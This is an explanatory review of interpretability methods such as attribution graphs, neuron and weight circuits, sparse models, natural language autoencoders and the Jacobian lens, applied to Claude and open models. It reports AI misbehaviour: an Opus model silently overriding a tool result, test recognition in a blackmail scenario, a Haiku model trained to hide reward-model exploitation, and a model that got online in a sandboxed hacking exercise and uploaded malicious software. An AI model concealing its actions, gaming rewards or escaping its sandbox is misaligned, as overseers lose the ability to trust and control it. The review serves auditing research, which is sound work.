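To study one prompt, the researchers add back the missing part of each MLP output as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the original model's values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

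An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected copy at work. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

edge = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st measures how far the output of s points along the input vector of t, including any part that attention carries from one token to another. Everything between two features is now linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a total input of 10. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 1.5, its edge is 6, and it supplies 60% of that input.

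Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. For each node, they take the absolute values of the incoming edges and scale them to add up to 1. To find a node's overall influence, they multiply these shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. If the Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to the "Austin" feature, which supplies half the input to the output, that path counts for 0.3. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes. That graph scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important nodes' input it accounted for, and keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

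Finally, the researchers group nodes with related meanings by hand. They tried to automate this, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

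In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that promote "Austin". The researchers concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps here, though it also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

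They then took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because almost any damage might stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few kinds of damage would make it output the capital of California. But the swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on Texas and how much on the shortcut. The researchers chose how strongly to push the features, and they had to push harder when they swapped in places that weren't US states.

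The 36 + 59 example in *Circuit Tracing* is a harder test because the predictions are numbers. One path in the graph estimates the sum at roughly 92, and another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing those for the 9 should give 92, from 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph shows the right kind of mechanism but isn't accurate enough to predict every answer.

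### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't define the term, so this is a rough impression. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that each covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Unlike a researcher, someone investigating a particular failure can't move on to another prompt when a graph is uninformative.

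A common reason for failure is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

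Error nodes are a more serious problem for security. In another test, the team asked Haiku to write malware, partly disguising the request with scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reconstructed this prompt poorly. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Many jailbreaks also use unusual text, so the method is likely to work worst on the prompts that matter most to a security team.

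The graphs also show only active features, though an inactive feature can determine the answer. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, one has to find out why those features were off, but the standard graph doesn't include them.

Finally, the replacement model may reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. To test this, the researchers made the same small changes to the features of both models. One layer later, the directions of the effects had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew with each layer after that, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less reliable than a short one.

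Other researchers can check some of this, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it possible to draw attribution graphs for several open-weight models. But each graph explains one token, so tracing a long task would take a great many graphs.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation. The circuit is sufficient if the model still behaves normally when they ablate everything else, and necessary if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. It should also be minimal, with no parts it could do without, because the whole model would pass the other two tests.

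Arora and colleagues measure sufficiency with a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the measure when only the circuit works normally, and m(nothing) is its value when every component is ablated. If the whole model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

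To measure necessity, they ablate the circuit and put the score of what remains into the same formula. A score of 0.85 gives a result of 0.1. They call this result completeness, and its best value is 0. Anthropic's team uses "completeness" for the share of a graph's important inputs that the graph can account for, where the best value is 1. Readers comparing the two literatures can easily mistake a good result for a bad one, or the reverse.

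### Circuits of neurons

Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, the list of numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each of these numbers is a mixture of all the layer's neurons, and is as arbitrary a unit as a coordinate of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, circuits for the same task were about 100 times smaller.

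Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, a result comparable to that of sparse autoencoder features. But starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections for over 80% faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

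They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama trained for chat. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with learned features in a different model. Changing a group's activations changed the answer for every group except the one for the word "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

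The agreement between the two models is good evidence that the Texas step is real and not something the transcoder created. It is weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons, because choosing neurons for their clear descriptions makes a clear explanation more likely.

The Anthropic team had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on every measure it used. But the team first switched off all neurons below a certain activation, whereas Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. A fair comparison would use the same selection method for neurons and transcoder features in one model.

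### Circuits of weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied Goodfire's method, VPD, to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Each subcomponent of a weight matrix reads a single direction in the incoming activation and writes a single direction to the output. The training has three main aims:

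- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.

About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the model, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Unlike a transcoder, the method covers attention layers as well as MLPs. However, when the researchers removed the unneeded subcomponents in various ways, the model's predictions were only as good as the original's had been after 8% to 27% of its training.

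A study of the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why two very different circuits can pass the same test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" with everything else switched off, and found a set of six. Some of these carry the information that a princess is female to the next token. The rest respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

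They then searched for a larger circuit that would still work when an adversary removed the most damaging combination of other subcomponents it could find. This circuit had 150 subcomponents.

| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6-part circuit | Probability of "her", 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
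| Removed in a damaging combination | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Both circuits pass the ordinary test, and both even beat the full model. Only the last row separates them.

A circuit can look both sufficient and necessary while leaving out components that affect the answer. Suppose component A raises the score for "her" by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a circuit without them looks sufficient. It also looks necessary, because A and B can't produce the answer on their own. Yet removing only one of them would change the score by 3. If two components instead supply the same information, a circuit needs only one of them to be sufficient, and two researchers could reasonably pick different ones.

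The missing 144 parts could matter a great deal for predicting whether a model would behave differently after an edit or on an unusual prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have this weakness, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once.

Deciding how strong to make the adversary in the stricter test is difficult. The adversary can make a good explanation fail by exploiting accidental overlaps between parts that never normally interact. When the researchers attacked their decomposition of the whole model in a similar way, it was fairly robust after 20 steps of adversarial search but had completely failed by 160. They suggest requiring only as much robustness as the intended use needs, but don't have a rule for deciding how much that is.

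### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

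For 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. These circuits alone were enough to perform the tasks, and ablating them severely damaged the model's performance.

A person can follow every step of the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

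Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. A longer list dilutes this average, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that a circuit can be useful, because it led the researchers to a failure they hadn't known about, which also occurred in models they hadn't traced.

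A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team doesn't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models.

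Researchers hope to learn about ordinary models by studying sparse ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A second attempt, involving colons at the ends of lines, had a weaker effect.

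*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and explains single weights. It reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

### What MIB measures

There are many ways to find a circuit, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare how well they work on the same tasks and models. The four tasks are naming the recipient in a sentence such as "John gave an apple to", arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The largest model is Llama 3.1 8B.

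Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and their faithfulness is plotted against size. Two scores summarise the curve. One is the area under it, which rewards methods that find the components that help the model do the task. The other measures the gap between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so the best value is 0, and a circuit is penalised for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. The second score is more useful to an auditor, who needs to know what the model does, including its mistakes.

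Integrated gradients did best overall. On the science questions, its gap for Llama was 0.11 for the easy set and 0.22 for the hard one, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Exact activation patching wasn't always better than the estimates. On the apple task, its gap was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for a small Qwen model, while integrated gradients had a gap of 0.02 for the same Qwen model. One likely reason is that exact patching is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples. It also measures each connection on its own, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

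Most of these scores measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a circuit matches the one the model uses. MIB checks this with one model, which the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time.

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If the method has found where the model stores it, replacing the stored value with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama, this swap worked at best 65% of the time for a method trained with labelled examples, 58% for a selection of the raw numbers in the model's activations and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. The raw numbers came from the residual stream, so the result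 doesn't show how well MLP neurons would have done.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a 2025 competition using MIB improved on the original results by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable. But the tasks are much easier than the work people now give to AI agents. In a talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Yonatan Belinkov, one of MIB's creators, said that interpretability had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models and took a lot of work, and he argued for more automation.

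### No agreed definition of a circuit

Researchers agree that a circuit is a set of connected parts, but they define the parts differently. A part may be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a piece of a weight matrix. A circuit may also explain either a single answer or a whole task. Because of these differences, circuit sizes and scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other.

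| Source | Parts | Behaviour | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons | Subject–verb agreement | About 200 neurons | Nearly perfect faithfulness |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Learned features | Completing one acronym | 55 nodes | Accounts for 0.70 of important inputs |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Pieces of weights | Predicting "her" in one sentence | 150 subcomponents | Probability of 0.443 in the adversarial test, against 0.586 for the model |
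| Gao and colleagues | Nodes in a weight-sparse model | Closing a quotation | 12 nodes | Nearly perfect on the task |

The result also depends on which activations replace the originals. In MIB's apple task, attribution patching had a gap of 0.03 for GPT-2 when the researchers chose the circuit by swapping in activations from a second prompt, and 0.29 when they used average activations. The second prompt helps define the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than why it prefers Mary to John.

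Researchers also disagree about whether a graph of influences explains a computation at all. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate the model's answer from their own attribution graphs without the model. The graphs record how strongly each part of the model influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule connecting them, so they don't determine what would happen on a different prompt. The quotation circuit in the sparse model comes much closer to such a rule.

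Using neurons would settle the choice of parts, but two auditors who wanted comparable circuits would still have to agree in advance on the prompts, the values to substitute during ablation and how hard to search for damaging combinations.

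## Putting a model's internal state into words

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and the result depends on how the researchers divide up the model. Two methods Anthropic published in 2026 skip this division and translate a whole activation (the residual stream at one token and one layer) into words. A natural language autoencoder writes several short passages about the activation. The Jacobian lens lists the words the activation makes the model more likely to produce. Anyone can read the results, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

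### Rebuilding an activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but has English text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

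- The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where its prompt would normally have a token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages about it.
- The reconstructor reads those passages and calculates an activation from them. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the original activation came from.

Training tries to make the rebuilt activation ĥ match the original h. With h̄ for the average activation, the researchers measure success as

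fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If guessing h̄ gave an average error of 0.50 and the NLA an error of 0.15, the score would be 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent on the reconstruction error. The verbalizer can't, because the error depends on its choice of words, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation. If they lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

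This reward does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The team prevented this by first training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

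Opus wrote the summaries under instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. These summaries served as training examples, which is partly why the finished descriptions sound like reports of a model's thoughts.

### What the evaluations measured

The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through each model. It tested them on five tasks where it knew roughly what an activation should contain, such as user traits implied by the conversation. Results improved during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. This NLA had the worst reconstruction of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks, so reconstruction scores are a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

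Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that could read the whole prompt would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests therefore show that training helps, but not that an NLA reveals anything that isn't available from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces harder tests, about things that the open model Qwen3-8B can't or won't state when asked. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, from nine options. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the researchers also ask Qwen directly, in 32 wordings.

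Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could also develop a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the Anthropic team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at points in the text well before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language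 Opus later used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and found such examples when it searched the training data. This is the best case for the method because the confirmation came from the training data and didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation.

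In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account by showing that both numbers influenced the answer, 491 more than 492. The graph was necessary because a description of what an activation contains doesn't show which of two stored numbers the model will use.

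The reconstructor also lets researchers run experiments in which they edit a description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's own activation. While Opus was writing a couplet, they changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", and the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might only show that adding "mouse" to the description makes the word more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. Opus had a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it gave even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

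### Signs that Claude recognised a test

Safety tests often put a model in an invented scenario, and the results are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In one scenario, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the scenario was a test. But the NLA's text for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

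To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grading model check their descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. The rate was under 1% in real conversations.

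Nobody can directly check what Claude "believed", so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered Opus towards representing a test and fell when they steered Opus away from doing so. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to lower the measure, though several of those differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

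These checks are good evidence that the measure responds to something relevant. The percentages are less informative, because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The measure may also flag transcripts where testing is only a topic and the model doesn't believe it is being tested. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It also counted the SWE-bench description "Consistent with swebench task format", which could mean only that Opus recognised a familiar kind of text.

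The NLA measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test, and even descriptions of tokens next to such statements contained no sign of that suspicion. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

### Finding a planted motive

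The team also tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases in these scores, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind these odd habits.

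Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. A typical successful agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases".

That is a clear improvement, but most runs still failed. If runs were independent, ten of them would have about a three-in-four chance of finding the motive at least once, and someone would then have to pick the right report out of ten. The benefit also depended on what else the agents could search. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, found those documents easily, and an NLA didn't help them further. Agents with all the training data mostly searched the later stages, and an NLA did raise their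 success rate. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models, though it did mention individual biases.

Another possible explanation is that the verbalizer detected chocolate in the activation and generated the rest from its own weights. It started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, so those weights already contained the fictional study. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but only an activation that contained the motive would show that the target was using it at that moment.

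### Invented details

Some NLA descriptions contain plainly false details. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors occurred at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce them.

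Reconstruction doesn't prevent false statements, because they can still be useful to the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still points it towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims on a related subject, then unrelated claims. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

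Researchers found that a verbalizer's claims about the general theme were more often true than its claims about specific details, and that a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared only once. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most in an audit are about what the model is doing internally. The same patterns may not hold for those claims, since a verbalizer with a consistent misconception would also repeat it.

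A description of a model's internal state can be true but uninformative because it only restates the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. It tested 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the text can't explain this result, but guessing from the hints might.

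Even a true and informative description may fall short of an explanation. The reward requires the description to distinguish one activation from others, which it can do without explaining the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the rebuilt activation is the state of a layer that has just processed a prompt containing the description. A close match therefore shows that processing a description of a state can produce a similar state, but not how the target model arrived at the original one.

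### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, dispenses with the second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking what would happen if one slightly changed the residual stream at some layer. The change would spread through the later layers and alter the model's final state, at that token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, records the size of each effect. On a single prompt, it mixes what an activation generally makes the model say with what happens in that particular context. So the researchers average it:

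J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Averaging over every position t, every position t′ at or after it, and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer. Suppose that in three contexts, a small push in one direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 4, and the score for "web" by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens connects the direction only with "spider".

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step, which turns a state into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, applies that final step directly to h. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones.

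### What the swaps showed

The readouts often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with an equal amount of "ant", Sonnet answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this kind, a random swap produced the answer that matched the substituted word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

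Swapping the animals worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the direction for "ant" already contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The part of an activation that the lens can put into words is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into the part that the lens could express, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping in another concept's small part put that concept among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the other 93% or so did this only 5% of the time. This also shows a weakness in scoring NLAs by the variance they explain, because an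 NLA that explains 70% could still miss the small part that has a large effect on the answer.

The lens does not show much of the model's computation. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of even length, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no line length appeared in the lens, and swapping the numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length, the number appeared and swapping it changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful habit might likewise leave no trace in the lens if a model had practised it enough.

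Gurnee's team compares the lens's contents to the "global workspace" in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, people can report information and reason with it when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close parallels but also limits to the comparison. A transformer lacks the feedback loops that the theory relies on in the brain. The comparison concerns function, and Gurnee's team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

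### The lens in audits, and the J++ version

In a version of the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for a set of such words from its activations. The share of responses in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The natural interpretation is that recognising the test had kept Sonnet from attempting blackmail. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers a more mundane explanation. Removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and the absence of those words may then change its later reasoning.

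Single words are also easy to misread. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a faulty tool's result, the lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned that result. The prompt had described tool calls as private, which probably explains the word, but an auditor might take it for a plan to deceive.

Many concepts don't have a single token. The reviewer's team, which reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the lens output for ambiguous sentences. The reviewer suspects that other models have similar concepts that the lens can't show because their vocabularies lack a token for them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to solve this by scoring whole phrases against an activation, but its method needs a list of candidate phrases.

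In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every position equal weight, even though some add mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights, which mainly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words and adopts *R-lens*'s modified way of calculating derivatives, which gives clearer readouts in early layers. The result is still one matrix per layer, so people can use it exactly as before. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

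The lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the logit lens beat it in all 11 layers tested, even after the author increased the number of text samples from 30 to 150. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because GPT-2 is tiny and old, and Gurnee's team had studied only large models. A comment on the review describes a more worrying result for auditors, from a test of whether the lens could detect that a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies in the text, and this lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

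### Checking one method against another

Both methods describe a model's state at one moment, while a neuron description covers one component across many texts. They also differ greatly in the resources they require.

| | Neuron descriptions | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A description and tests for every neuron | About 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model | About 8 GPU-hours for a rough version on a 397-billion-parameter model |
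| Each reading | Look up the active neurons | Generate about 500 tokens | One matrix multiplication per layer |
| Detail | When one neuron fires and what it adds | Several sentences, including how ideas relate | A ranked list of single tokens |
| Most direct test | Predict activations on new text, or ablate the neuron | Compare with the prompt, or edit the text and steer | Swap or remove a word's direction |

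Applying an NLA to every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider this impractical for longer transcripts. They can reduce training by reusing an NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in reconstruction.

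The J-lens is cheaper than NLAs but isn't always an adequate substitute. In an appendix, Gurnee's team gave an auditing agent each tool in turn. The J-lens did about as well as NLAs in some settings, but much worse on language switching and on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. The comparison may favour NLAs, because the answers used for scoring relied on NLA findings, and the reviewer doubts that all those answers were correct.

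An auditor could use the lens to scan a long transcript, apply an NLA where the words look odd, and then examine the neurons. In the Russian case, the auditor would look for neurons that are active at the suspicious token and whose descriptions concern Russian. If switching them off removes both the references to Russian and the Russian reply, that supports the NLA's account with evidence that anyone with the weights can check. If only the references disappear, the NLA was probably describing something that didn't cause the reply.

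The check also works in reverse. If a neuron's description mentions Colorado, increasing the neuron's activation should make Colorado appear in the lens output and in the NLA's text. If Utah appears too, the description is probably too narrow.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' output vectors, so those interpretations can't independently confirm a lens readout. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron are a better check. The reviewer also expects that NLAs and the lens agree partly because both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary.

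## Explaining long tasks and unexpected behaviour

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the Jacobian lens describe one activation at a time, but AI agents now work on a single task for hours. People mostly want an explanation when an agent does something it shouldn't have. In one 2026 test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. It got online and uploaded malicious software to a public site. An explanation of that run has to cover why the model kept going for so long, and a description of one activation is unlikely to do that.

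### A billion activations

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, predicts text nearly as well when only 320 expert neurons per layer stay active on each token. It has 40 layers, so accounting for those neurons means accounting for

320 × 40 = 12,800 activations per token

and, for an agent that processes 100,000 tokens,

12,800 × 100,000 = 1.28 billion activations.

Someone who read one activation per second, day and night, would need about 40 years. The activation count behind this estimate is too low because it leaves out attention and the shared expert. Adding only the shared expert's neurons would raise the count to about 3.3 billion. A total of 100,000 tokens is also not a lot for an agent. In another incident, an internal Anthropic model spent roughly 50,000 tokens on the single question of whether the internet it had reached was real.

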